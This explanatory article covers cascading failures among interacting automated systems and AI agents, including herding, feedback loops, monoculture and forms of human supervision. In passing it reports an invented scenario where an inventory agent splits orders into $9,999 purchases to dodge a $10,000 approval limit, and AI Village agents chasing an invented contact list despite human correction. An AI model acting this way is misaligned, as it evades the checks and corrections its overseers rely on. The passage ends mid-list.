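# Cascading failures among interacting automated systems: herding, feedback loops and human supervision

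## What it means for automated systems to fail together

In a cascading failure, or cascade, one system's error causes errors in others, and the total harm far exceeds the harm from the first error. Blackouts and bank runs are old examples. Automated systems, which are programs that make decisions or take actions without a person choosing each one, can fail this way when they read each other's outputs, share a model or act on the same market, network or road. Some are conventional algorithms, such as trading programs and the controllers that move work between machines in a data centre. Others are AI agents, which run on a large language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) and can plan, use tools and exchange messages.

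In an invented case, a chain of home-goods shops has 400 electric heaters in its warehouse. An agent that counts stock from camera images drops a zero and reports 40. The chain's ordering agent, which is set to keep 400 heaters in stock, orders 360 more. Its pricing agent reads the same count, treats heaters as scarce and raises the price from $50 to $55. Within the hour, pricing agents at four rival firms have raised their prices too, although their own warehouses are full.

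### Three routes to a collective failure

The surplus order is an error passed along a dependency. The ordering agent has nothing to compare the count with, so it does correct arithmetic on a wrong number. Such an error reaches only the systems that use the figure, directly or indirectly, but it can become more expensive at every step. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives another invented example, in which a factory's forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then buys materials for 105,000 units at rush prices, a planning agent moves workers off other products, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouse space in three states. By the time a manager notices, the factory has signed contracts based on the misreading. In the heater case, a simple check at the handoff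 would be enough, because yesterday's count minus yesterday's sales is nowhere near 40.

Nobody sent the rivals the count, so their price rises need another explanation. They are an example of herding, in which many systems take the same action at once because they copy each other or are alike. Herding is not a failure in itself. If a cold snap had emptied every warehouse, all five simultaneous price rises would have been sensible. Herding does harm when the shared action is mistaken, or when an action that is harmless from one system is damaging from thousands. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of shopping agents that all leave their insurers or energy suppliers at once because one competitor has cut its price slightly.

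In a feedback loop, a system's output changes its own later input, directly or through other systems. Suppose the ordering agents at all five firms treat a rising market price as a warning of shortage and order early. The manufacturer runs low, wholesale prices go up, and the pricing agents raise retail prices again, which sets off more early orders. Correcting the count to 400 will not stop the price rises at this point, because the shortage has become real. Whether a disturbance fades or grows depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies it. With a gain of 0.5, an initial 10% price rise comes back as 5%, then 2.5%, and fades. With a gain of 1.2, it comes back as 12%, then 14.4%, and keeps growing until something else lowers the gain, such as customers refusing to pay.

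### Copying and likeness

The four rivals may have raised their prices for either of two reasons, and an observer who sees only the prices cannot tell which. The pricing agents may have copied one another, each giving competitors' price rises more weight than the evidence of its own full warehouse. In the extreme case, which economists call an informational cascade, each decider rationally ignores its own evidence and follows those before it. Alternatively, the agents may be so alike that they respond to the same information in the same way, even without any information about one another. For example, all four might run on the same language model and misread a manufacturer's notice about an unusual rush order as a sign of a shortage.

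Hiding competitors' prices from the agents would separate the two explanations, because only agents that had been copying would stop moving together. A remedy for one may therefore do nothing for the other. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report treats copying and likeness as separate pathways to "false consensus", an agreement among agents on a wrong conclusion, and lists different controls for each. Designers can counter copying by collecting each agent's answer before showing it the others', varying the order in which agents contribute, or adding an agent whose task is to dissent. They can counter likeness by mixing models and prompts.

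Reid and colleagues describe how a false belief spread in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share an online workspace. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event there when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that came across the file then treated it as proof that the list existed. The agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The false belief spread even though the group contained models from different companies, so mixing models is not always enough to prevent copying, though one anecdote cannot show that it is useless.

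In a monoculture, many deciders rely on the same model, data or rule, so they err together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that only well-funded developers can build the most capable models, so a great many AI agents are likely to run on a few of them, though they add that newcomers had recently produced competitive models more cheaply. Buying from several vendors helps less than one might hope, because rival models often share training data and methods (Reid and colleagues, 2025). The severity of a monoculture can be measured by the effective number of independent deciders, which is the number of unrelated deciders whose average would vary as much as that of the actual, correlated group. For example, five pricing agents running on one model might be equivalent to little more than one independent decider.

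### Coupling, and parts that work as designed

Coupling is how strongly and how quickly a change in one system affects what another does. People have weeks to notice the wrong count if the ordering agent runs once a month and a clerk walks past the shelves every day, but almost no time if the agent runs every minute and the supplier ships automatically.

Systems can be coupled without exchanging messages. The five pricing agents affect one another only through the market, an arrangement that Reid and colleagues call "substrate coupling". This coupling is easy to overlook, because a firm can list every program its agent sends data to and still miss the rival whose prices respond. Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to make networks larger, because software is easy to duplicate, and denser, because general-purpose agents can deal with many kinds of system. They also expect interactions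 to become faster.

In a tightly coupled group, every part can work as designed while the whole fails. Reid and colleagues write in their 2025 report that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The ordering agent restored the stock level that its owner asked for. The pricing agents raised prices on signs of scarcity, as their owners would have wanted. Even the counting agent may have been within its specification, if the chain bought it knowing that it misreads one count in 500. A late lorry could have started the same feedback loop without any mistake by an agent. Hammond and colleagues point out that a system that works as intended locally can contribute to significant harm globally, and that testing the system in isolation will miss this.

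This is a claim about testing, and it should not excuse whoever chose to let orders go out on an unverified count. A joint trial of the five firms' agents might also have exposed the loop, but no single firm controlled all of them, so nobody could run one.

### How recent reports classify the risk

Several groups have sorted these dangers into categories, but the three routes do not match those categories one to one. In a February 2025 report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues first classify failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as in a market. They then list seven risk factors. "Network effects" include both errors that spread between agents and agents that fail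 alike because they share a model, while "destabilising dynamics" include feedback loops. The other five concern private information, selection pressures, commitment and trust, goals or abilities that arise only in the group, and security.

The study supports this scheme with real events, earlier research and a few small experiments. In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as for teenagers or as humour, and tried to answer the questions from the latest version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This shows that losses can accumulate along a chain, at least with a model that is now old and instructions that encouraged dropping detail. No later system acted on the errors, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm they do. The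 Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report*, its announcement of the study, that most of the dynamics in question "have not yet emerged".

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, produced both reports by Reid and colleagues. The one from 2025 covers agents inside a single organisation and names six failure modes:

- cascading reliability failures
- communication failures between agents
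- monoculture collapse, which is herding by likeness
- conformity bias, which is herding by copying
- deficient theory of mind, where agents fail to allow for what other agents know or intend
- mixed motives, where agents pursue their own targets at the organisation's expense

Reid and colleagues illustrate each failure with an invented scenario and suggest ways to test for it. They state that they do not assess how severe the failures would be.

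In their August 2026 report, funded by the Australian government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Reid and colleagues widened the subject to agents that belong to different organisations. They sort deployments by who governs them: one organisation, several organisations under agreed rules, or no common authority. This helps identify who could act. The heater chain can add a check to its own count, but it has no authority to pause its rivals' pricing agents. Reid and colleagues drew on published studies, consultations with industry (for which they thank ten people) and more invented examples. Among the firms consulted, deliberately connected agents were still rare, with coding tools the main exception. Data on real failures were also scarce, and the researchers expect worries about reputation to keep them scarce.

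In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) built another classification from existing literature and two scenarios, including one in which trading agents herd in an electricity market. They say research on the subject is just beginning. These reports are therefore better guides to what could go wrong among AI agents than to how often it does. Conventional algorithms have a longer record, including the 2010 flash crash in American shares.

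### Forms of human supervision

Under approval, a person must agree before a system takes an action. The heater chain might require a buyer to sign off any order above 200 units. Under monitoring, systems act freely while a person watches and can step in. If that person is away from the desk, actions wait under approval but go ahead under monitoring. Neither method helps much if the person sees only what the agents see. A buyer who compares an order for 360 heaters with a reported stock of 40 will find the order reasonable. Reid and colleagues also warn that people who face constant requests come to approve them by reflex. They propose that firms cap each reviewer's load and add known errors to the queue to check whether anyone catches them.

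A preset limit is a rule that people set in advance and a machine enforces, such as a cap on orders, spending or rate of change. A circuit breaker is a preset limit that pauses activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. For example, it might halt repricing once heater prices have moved more than 8% in an hour. Limits act faster than people can, but people have to choose the number beforehand, and an agent with a target to meet may find a way round it. In one of the 2025 scenarios from Reid and colleagues, the finance chief must approve any order over $10,000, and an inventory agent avoids this by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. Limiting each system also doesn't limit their combined activity. Five firms that each keep to a limit of 400 heaters can still order 2,000 in a day from a manufacturer that holds 1,000.

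In the remaining form, people stop a system and restart it. Reid and colleagues point out that agents started by another agent can keep running after it stops unless the shutdown signal reaches them too. Stopping the ordering agent also doesn't cancel an order that another company has already accepted. Restarting from the wrong count would produce the same order again, so people need a saved state they know is good. If a failure has spread across several companies' systems, no single operator can halt all of it.

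### What each kind of evidence can show

Whether any of this supervision interrupts a cascade is an empirical question, and its parts require different kinds of evidence. Theorists derive how much copying, or what loop gain, turns a small error into a large one under certain assumptions about the deciders. They cannot tell from the derivation whether real pricing agents meet those assumptions.

Experimenters can establish causes. For example, they can hide rivals' prices from a randomly chosen half of the agents and attribute the difference in behaviour to that change. But their settings are small, and Reid and colleagues ask in the 2025 report whether an agent that is greedy in a stylised game would also be greedy in a real negotiation. Researchers can use simulation to run a whole market thousands of times, but the results depend on how they modelled the customers.

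Measuring systems in use can show how common a pattern is, such as what share of firms rely on the same pricing model or how often their prices move in the same minute. It usually doesn't show the cause, because a shared event such as a cold snap also moves prices together.

Accident investigators can reconstruct a full sequence, from the dropped zero to the empty shelves, including what the operators saw and when they acted. But they lack a comparison group. They study the day heater prices went out of control, not the many days a clerk noticed a wrong count and fixed it, so a common and mostly harmless error can look like a sure cause of disaster. According to Reid and colleagues, public databases of AI incidents also mostly miss the failures that somebody contained, because they record a failure only once the harm is public.

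## The theory of herding by copying and by likeness

Two economics papers published in 1992 set out the theory of copying: Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Both showed that people who reason correctly can end up making the same mistake by copying one another, even if they gain nothing by conforming.

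### A lead of two

Suppose pricing agents at many firms decide, one after another, whether a heater shortage is real. Both answers are equally likely at the start. Each agent has one private piece of evidence, called a signal, such as a message from its own supplier. Signals are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each agent sees whether earlier agents raised or held their prices, but not their signals, and it gains only by being right. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own signal.

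The first agent has only its own signal, so its price reveals that signal to everyone. If the second agent's signal disagrees with the first, the two cancel out and the agent follows its own, so its price also reveals its signal. If both earlier agents raised their prices, the third can count two signals for a shortage. Even if its own signal points the other way, one signal for a shortage is left over, and the chance that the shortage is real is 70%. The third agent therefore raises its price whatever its supplier said, and the fourth learns nothing from watching it. The fourth agent and every agent after it are then in the same position as the third, which is called an informational cascade.

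If the first two agents disagree, their signals cancel and the third starts afresh. The herd forms once one answer leads by two. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases they split, and the next pair faces the same odds. The herd therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. Only about 1% of sequences are still undecided after ten agents, and adding more agents does not make the herd more accurate, because they all rely on the same lead of two.

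The rule for breaking ties affects how often a herd is wrong. In Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's model, undecided people toss a coin, and the formula gives a wrong herd about 25% of the time. A second agent whose signal contradicts the first agent's choice will sometimes copy that choice because of the coin toss, so the third may join a herd based on only one signal. An agent working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying under this rule is only a small improvement.

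A vote among agents that can't see one another becomes much more reliable than a herd as the number of voters grows. With the same 70% signals, a majority of five is wrong about 16% of the time, which is about as often as a herd of any size. A majority of 11 is wrong about 8% of the time, and a majority of 101 less than once in 50,000 votes.

In a starker example from Banerjee, 100 diners choose in turn between two restaurants. They all know that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one and B a 49% chance. Ninety-nine diners have private signals in favour of B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second diner's signal cancels the first's, so she relies on the 51% and chooses A, and everybody else follows. Ignoring her own signal does her no harm, but it deprives the 98 diners after her of the information her choice would have given them. Banerjee calls this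 loss the "herd externality".

### What breaks the herd

The result depends on agents seeing each other's actions but not the reasons for them. In a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues compare this case with one in which everyone also sees earlier agents' signals. When they do, evidence keeps accumulating and the group eventually settles on the right answer. The pricing agents could share their signals by publishing their suppliers' messages next to their prices, if rivals could trust the messages.

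Stronger signals also help, but more finely graded ones may not. The survey reports a proof by Smith and Sørensen that a sequence of deciders is sure to learn the truth eventually only if some signals, however rare, are arbitrarily strong. Replacing "shortage" and "no shortage" with a ten-point scale doesn't meet that condition, and an informational cascade still forms. A wider choice of actions can reveal more, since a small change in belief may show up as a small change in price. But when signals are right only 51% of the time, the survey's calculations show no gain from increasing the number of available actions from three to 49.

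Banerjee proposes stopping the first few deciders from seeing anyone else's choice. If the first 11 pricing agents set their prices without seeing each other's, later agents can infer 11 private signals from those prices, and the chance of a wrong herd falls from 16% to about 5%. The first 11 agents are worse off, because each is wrong 30% of the time.

The order in which agents decide also matters. Suppose the first agent's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone knows it. The second agent should now defer to the first even when its own signal disagrees, so the whole herd follows one signal and is wrong 29% of the time. A designer who puts the best model first can therefore make the group less accurate. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority.

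*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general rule for when deciders ignore their own signals. A decider uses its own signal only while the belief it draws from earlier actions is no stronger than that signal. After two price rises, that belief is about 84%, which outweighs a 70% signal but not a 90% one. Whoever controls the accuracy of the signals can therefore influence when a herd starts. In the paper's model, a planner who wants everyone to make a particular choice will sometimes pay to make the signals less accurate.

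Herds of this kind are also fragile. If a public report as reliable as one supplier's message contradicts the herd, the lead drops from two to one, and the next agent's own signal can again affect its choice. The AI Village agents, however, kept searching for an invented contact list after people had corrected them. Agents that reasoned as the theory assumes, and trusted those people, would have stopped much sooner.

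### A theorem about language-model agents

Jain and Krishnamurthy, in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models* (2025), applied the theory to AI agents. In their model, each agent has a language model that reads a text and reduces it to a simple label. A second program uses Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) to combine the label with the belief drawn from earlier agents' actions. It then takes the action with the lowest expected loss. They prove that a sequence of such agents enters an informational cascade after a finite number of steps, with probability 1.

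The proof assumes a limited set of possible truths, private labels and public actions. It also covers agents that see the labels of their last few predecessors, if they disregard what those predecessors did. Sharing a few recent labels is not enough to prevent a herd, because a fixed number of labels provides only limited evidence, which the belief built up from older actions can outweigh.

The theorem implies that the agents will herd, but not that they will be wrong. Jain and Krishnamurthy give an example of a wrong herd. Their agents used the language model Mixtral-8x7B to judge whether a user was spreading hate speech, with labels that were right 80% of the time. The agents settled on the wrong answer from one of two starting beliefs.

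The herding comes from the Bayesian program, and the language model only supplies the signal. A chatbot that reads other agents' answers in its prompt may give them more or less weight than Bayes' rule would, and only experiments can show which. The theoretical model also treats the labels as independent once the truth is fixed. This is doubtful if all the agents use the same language model, because it may misread the same phrase every time.

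### Counting independent deciders

Agents that share such a weakness can err together without any contact. Suppose N agents estimate next week's demand for heaters, and none sees another's estimate. Let v be the variance of each estimate, a measure of how widely it scatters. Let r be the average correlation between two agents' estimates, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the group's average contains N terms of size v, one for each agent, and N(N−1) terms of size rv, one for each ordered pair, all divided by N²:

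variance of the average = [Nv + N(N−1)rv]/N² = v[1 + (N−1)r]/N

The average of M unrelated agents has variance v/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent deciders:

M = N/(1 + (N−1)r)

With 1,000 agents and r = 0.5, this is 1,000/500.5, or about two. As N grows, M approaches its ceiling of 1/r, so a million agents with the same correlation would still count as about two. At a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 voters count as about ten (*Odds Law*, 2026). Once a group is large, the only way to raise its effective number is to make its members less alike.

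The formula measures how much estimates vary together, so it does not detect a constant error. If every agent always overestimates demand by 50 heaters, r may be low even though the whole group is wrong.

The effective number also doesn't determine how often a majority vote goes wrong, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) explains. Suppose 1,000 agents, each right 70% of the time, all copy a single answer on half of occasions and decide independently on the rest. Their correlation is 0.5, so their effective number is about two. The majority is wrong on 30% of the copying occasions and almost never on the others, or about 15% of the time overall. For teams of language-model agents, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses an approximation that treats the vote count as a bell curve and needs only the effective number. It would give an error rate of about 27% for this group.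 The true rate depends on how the errors cluster, and extra voters can't lower it below the share of occasions on which a shared cause makes most of the group wrong, which is 15% here.

### A better algorithm that leaves its users worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm under ordinary conditions, even if it is more accurate than anything its users had before. Concern about monoculture usually centres instead on shocks, such as an unusual event that one widely used model handles badly.

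In a hypothetical example, two firms each hire one person from a pool with one outstanding applicant and others who are all equally good. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each firm has a recruiter who recognises the outstanding applicant half the time and otherwise ranks her near the bottom, and the two recruiters make their mistakes independently. A vendor's algorithm recognises her 70% of the time, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

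| Firm 1 relies on | Firm 2 relies on | Firm 1 hires her | Firm 2 hires her | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Recruiter | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Algorithm | Recruiter | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Each firm is better off with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. If the rival uses a recruiter, switching to the algorithm raises a firm's chance from 37.5% to 52.5%. If the rival uses the algorithm, going back to a recruiter lowers it from 35% to 32.5%. So both firms buy the algorithm, and both end up with 35% instead of the 37.5% they would have had with recruiters. When two recruiters work separately, one often notices an applicant the other missed, but neither firm hires an applicant whom the shared list misses.

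Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two conditions. The first is that when two independent rankings of equal accuracy disagree about who is best, the top choice on either list is still better, on average, than the second choice on that list. This gives the firm that hires second a reason to want an independent ranking. The second condition is that the second firm does better when the first used a less accurate ranking, since a good applicant is then more likely to be left. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total.

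The trap disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters. If recruiters are 50% accurate, the trap exists only when the algorithm's accuracy is between about 67% and 75%. Above that range, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm. The conditions for the trap also don't always hold. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect, and in one case with 15 candidates the second firm does better by using the same list as its rival than by using an equally accurate list of its own.

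The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are mostly small. In one case with three candidates and bell-shaped errors, the total value of those hired falls by about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. They also construct cases in which a bad hire costs more than he or she produces, where the shared algorithm can turn a gain into a loss.

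They left open how large the harm could be in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), by Robert Kleinberg (the earlier author is Jon Kleinberg), Sinanaj and Tardos, sets a limit. If no firm can gain by changing its source of advice while the others keep theirs, the total value of those hired is at least half of the best achievable, for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private advice. In the invented case, the figures are 70% and 85%. The guarantee requires that no hire has negative value and that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Without the second requirement, there is no limit to the loss. Even when both requirements hold, the guarantee allows a large loss, up to half of the best achievable value.

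The argument applies where decision-makers gain by choosing differently from one another, as when two firms can't hire the same person. It doesn't apply directly to agents that set prices, where a shared error causes harm in other ways.

### Telling copying from likeness

Copying and likeness can also occur together. *The Hybrid Confirmation Tree* (2026) notes that people's decisions are already correlated because they rely on similar information or process it in similar ways, and that social influence can add to this correlation.

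An experimenter can separate these causes by running the same agents three times. In the first run, each agent receives separately gathered evidence and can't see the others' decisions, so any correlation in their errors comes from how they process the evidence. In the second, all receive the same evidence, and sharing it accounts for the increase in correlation. In the third, they can also see one another's decisions, and copying accounts for any further increase. If 20 agents had a correlation of 0.2 in the second run and 0.6 in the third, their effective number would fall from about 4.2 to 1.6. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which people's predictions became more correlated once they could see one another's, and notes that this can make a crowd less accurate.

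Another way to tell copying from likeness is to run many separate groups. Copying makes the outcome depend on who goes first, so groups that start from the same position should reach different outcomes. If each member's private signal is right 70% of the time, about 16 groups in 100 would settle on the wrong answer. A flaw in a shared model would tend to push all 100 in the same direction. Bikhchandani and colleagues' survey describes an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts with parallel online music markets, where people could see what others had downloaded. A song's rank in one market was only weakly related to its rank in another, which suggests copying.

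Investigators usually can't arrange such comparisons for systems already in use. The order of events is only weak evidence of copying, because two identical agents with different reaction times will look like a leader and a follower. An accidental interruption, such as an hour-long outage in the feed of competitors' prices, is more informative because it hides the prices from the agents, as an experimenter would.

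## The theory of how a small error grows

Theories of herding explain why many systems make the same mistake at once, but not how large the mistake becomes when its effects feed back into those systems. In the simplest account, its growth depends only on the loop gain.

### Adding up the rounds

If the loop gain g is 0.5, a $10 rise in the wholesale price of a heater leads to early orders that add $5, then $2.50, and so on. The total rise is the first shock plus everything that follows from it:

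total = shock × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = shock/(1 − g)

With a gain of 0.5, the total is twice the shock, so the price ends up $20 higher. With a gain of 0.9, the total is ten times the shock. With a gain of 1, every round adds another $10, and the total grows without limit.

A small increase in gain matters much more when the gain is already high. Going from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the multiplier from 2 to about 2.2, but going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it from 10 to 20. Disturbances also last longer as the gain approaches 1. At a gain of 0.5, a shock falls below 1% of its original size after 7 rounds, while at 0.9 it takes 44. If small shocks are taking longer and longer to fade, operators therefore have some warning that the gain is nearing 1.

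When several systems respond to the same quantity, their gains add up. Suppose that when the price rises, each firm's early orders push it up by a further 15% of that rise. With one such firm, the gain is 0.15 and the total rise is less than a fifth larger than the initial one. With six firms, the combined gain is 0.9 and the total rise is ten times the initial one. A seventh firm brings the gain to 1.05, so each rise causes a larger one and the price keeps climbing. Each firm could test its own agent in an otherwise passive market, measure a gain of 0.15 and find nothing wrong.

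Loops that correct errors can also fail if they correct too much. Suppose agents respond to a surplus of 100 heaters by cutting orders so far that they create a shortage of 50, then respond to the shortage by creating a surplus of 25, and so on until the swings die out. If a surplus of 100 instead leads to a shortage of 120, and agents keep overcorrecting in the same proportion, the next surplus is 144 and the swings grow. Delay often causes overcorrection, because an agent that can't yet see the effect of yesterday's cut may make the same cut again today.

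### The $23 million book about flies

In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, for $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives both prices and a starting price of $35.54 for used copies. Eisen watched the listings and worked out the pricing rules, which The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) quotes from his blog post. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

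The two prices that Eisen first saw fit the second rule, since one is 1.270589 times the other. A full round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so the price doubles in just under three days. Ten rounds raise it from $2.2 million to $23.7 million, and it peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. If the sellers had started at about $135, the price would have taken 51 daily rounds to reach that peak, and neither seller would have stepped in for seven weeks.

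According to Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon*, Eisen guessed that profnath wanted to be just slightly cheaper than every other seller, and that bordeebook had no copy and would need to buy one if a customer ordered it. Each rule makes sense if the rival's price is fixed, but together they would have been stable only if bordeebook's markup had been below about 0.17%. Customers would normally slow such a spiral by refusing to pay, but neither rule took sales into account.

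On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. This corrected the price without changing the gain, and the climb began again. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reported that the book had reached $237.19 by 23 April. Four rounds at the old rate would have taken bordeebook's price to about $349, so one of the sellers may have changed its rule or its timing. The loop ended when profnath stopped taking part, as The Register reported on 26 April.

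### How a false claim spreads through a group

An error can also grow by reaching more agents. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models a team of AI agents as a network in which each agent reads messages from certain others, and follows a single false claim through it. In the model, the adoption rate, a, is the chance that an agent relies on the claim after reading it in one colleague's message. The correction rate, c, is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round.

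In a group of five agents that all read one another, one agent starts with the claim. Each round, a holder drops the claim with probability c, and an agent that reads a holder's message adopts it with probability a. After one round, the expected number of holders is 1 − c for the original holder plus 4a for the four agents that read its message. While holders are few, each contributes about the same amount, so their expected number is multiplied by about 1 − c + 4a every round. This multiplier is the group's loop gain, and it exceeds 1 when 4a is greater than c. If agents drop the claim 30% of the time and adopt it 5% of the time, the gain is 0.9 and the claim tends to die out. If they adopt it 10% of the time, the gain is 1.1 and the claim spreads until few agents are left to adopt it.

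For a network of any shape, Xie and colleagues replace the 4 with a number called the spectral radius:

early growth if a × spectral radius > c

The spectral radius is the average factor by which the number of message copies in circulation would eventually grow each round if every agent forwarded each message it received to all its readers. In the fully connected group of five, it is 4. If four workers instead exchange messages only with a coordinator, one message from the coordinator becomes four, and the workers return all four to the coordinator. The number of copies therefore quadruples every two rounds, and the spectral radius is 2. With a correction rate of 30%, false claims spread in this group once the adoption rate passes 15%, compared with 7.5% in the fully connected group of five and 2.5% in a fully connected group of 13. Agents in a larger fully connected group therefore have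 to be harder to fool, or quicker to correct themselves, to keep the same protection.

The condition works badly for a one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the one before it. In a chain of five agents, an error can be forwarded only four times, so the spectral radius is zero and the condition is never met, however likely the agents are to adopt the error. Yet the error can still pass down the whole chain. If each later agent has one chance to adopt it and does so 90% of the time, the error reaches the fifth agent in about 66% of cases. In a trial of such a chain by Xie and colleagues, a planted codeword reached 92% of the agents. The spectral radius is also zero when one agent supplies figures to 100 others and reads nothing from them, even though a single wrong figure could mislead them all.

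The condition covers errors that keep multiplying as they go round a loop. It does not limit how far an error travels on its first pass or how much harm it does when it arrives. No loop was involved when the factory ordered materials for 105,000 units instead of 10,500.

Even where there are loops, the model assumes that each message has an independent chance of persuading its reader. Agents that share a language model may instead all accept a claim or all reject it, an outcome that the average hides. The model also treats the adoption and correction rates as constant across tasks and agent roles. Xie and colleagues describe their measure as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

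### Thresholds and rare, enormous cascades

Some deciders act only after enough others have. A pricing agent might hold its price until a certain share of rivals have moved, and an investment fund might hold its shares until falling prices force it to sell. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, studied networks of such deciders. Each one watches a number of others, its neighbours, and switches permanently from "off" to "on" when the share of neighbours that are on reaches its threshold. Watts turned on a single decider in a random network of 10,000 and counted how many followed.

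With a threshold of 18%, an agent that watches five rivals will move as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%. An agent that watches six needs two rivals to move first. Watts calls an agent "vulnerable" if a single neighbour can tip it. He found that a small shock can spread across a large network only if the vulnerable agents form a connected cluster that extends through the network.

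The network can therefore be safe in two ways. If deciders have fewer than about one neighbour each, on average, there are too few links for a switch to spread far. If they have more than about six, most of them have too many neighbours for one to tip them. Between those limits, a single switch can spread through almost the whole network. It can even reach deciders that were stable at first, once several of their neighbours are on.

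Just inside the upper limit, the network looks safe, but a single shock can still take over all of it. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 deciders with about six neighbours each. One shock spread through the entire network and the others died out quickly, but nothing distinguished that shock from the others beforehand. At that rate, a system has about a 61% chance of getting through 500 shocks without a large failure, so a clean record of that length would be weak evidence of safety.

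Watts's results also complicate the advice to mix different models. When he gave deciders more varied thresholds while keeping the average the same, large cascades became possible in a wider range of networks. Some deciders then had very low thresholds, and they may have had many neighbours to pass the change on to. More variety in the number of neighbours made networks less vulnerable to a random shock, although a shock to one of the best-connected deciders was then more dangerous. Mixing models can reduce shared errors, as the effective number of independent deciders shows, but a designer who does it also needs to know how easily the most susceptible model changes its decision.

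Random networks represent a market or a team of agents only crudely. Hurd and Gleeson (2012), in *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights*, let some links count for more than others. They had financial networks in mind, where a bank may owe a large sum to one bank and a small sum to another. Watts said there was too little data on the sizes of real cascades to tell which of his patterns any actual system follows.

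### Slow loops through retraining

Some feedback loops take weeks or months to complete one cycle. Darius and colleagues distinguish sudden failures, such as a blackout, from slow erosion, such as the political polarisation they attribute partly to the algorithms that rank social media posts. One slow loop occurs when a developer retrains a model on recent data that the model's earlier decisions helped to shape.

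*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when such a loop settles down. In one example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose 60% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank treated them as having a 50% risk, and every point of predicted risk above 50% adds 0.3 points to the true rate. A model trained on the first results predicts 60%, the bank raises its rates, and 63% default. The retrained model predicts 63%, and 63.9% default. The figures settle at about 64.3%, because the initial 10-point excess over 50% is multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.3), which is the loop-gain formula again with a gain of 0.3.

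At this point, retraining produces the same model, a condition that Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. Because the predictions match the outcomes, a reviewer who compares the two will find nothing to correct, even though the bank's predictions cause 4.3 points of the default rate.

The stable model does not have the smallest error either. Perdomo and colleagues derive both models for a biased coin whose outcomes depend on the prediction, and their formulas also apply to the bank. If the bank judges its model by the average squared error, its best choice is to predict a 75% risk, after which 67.5% of the borrowers default. The prediction is 7.5 points too high, but it pushes the default rate further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict and reduces the error by more than the bias adds. A developer who chose the model with the smallest error in use would therefore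 cause more people to default than the stable model would.

The general condition for retraining to settle involves three quantities:

- ε, the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit
- β, how strongly a shift in the data, or in the parameters, changes the slope of the loss (the measure of error that training minimises)
- γ, how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point

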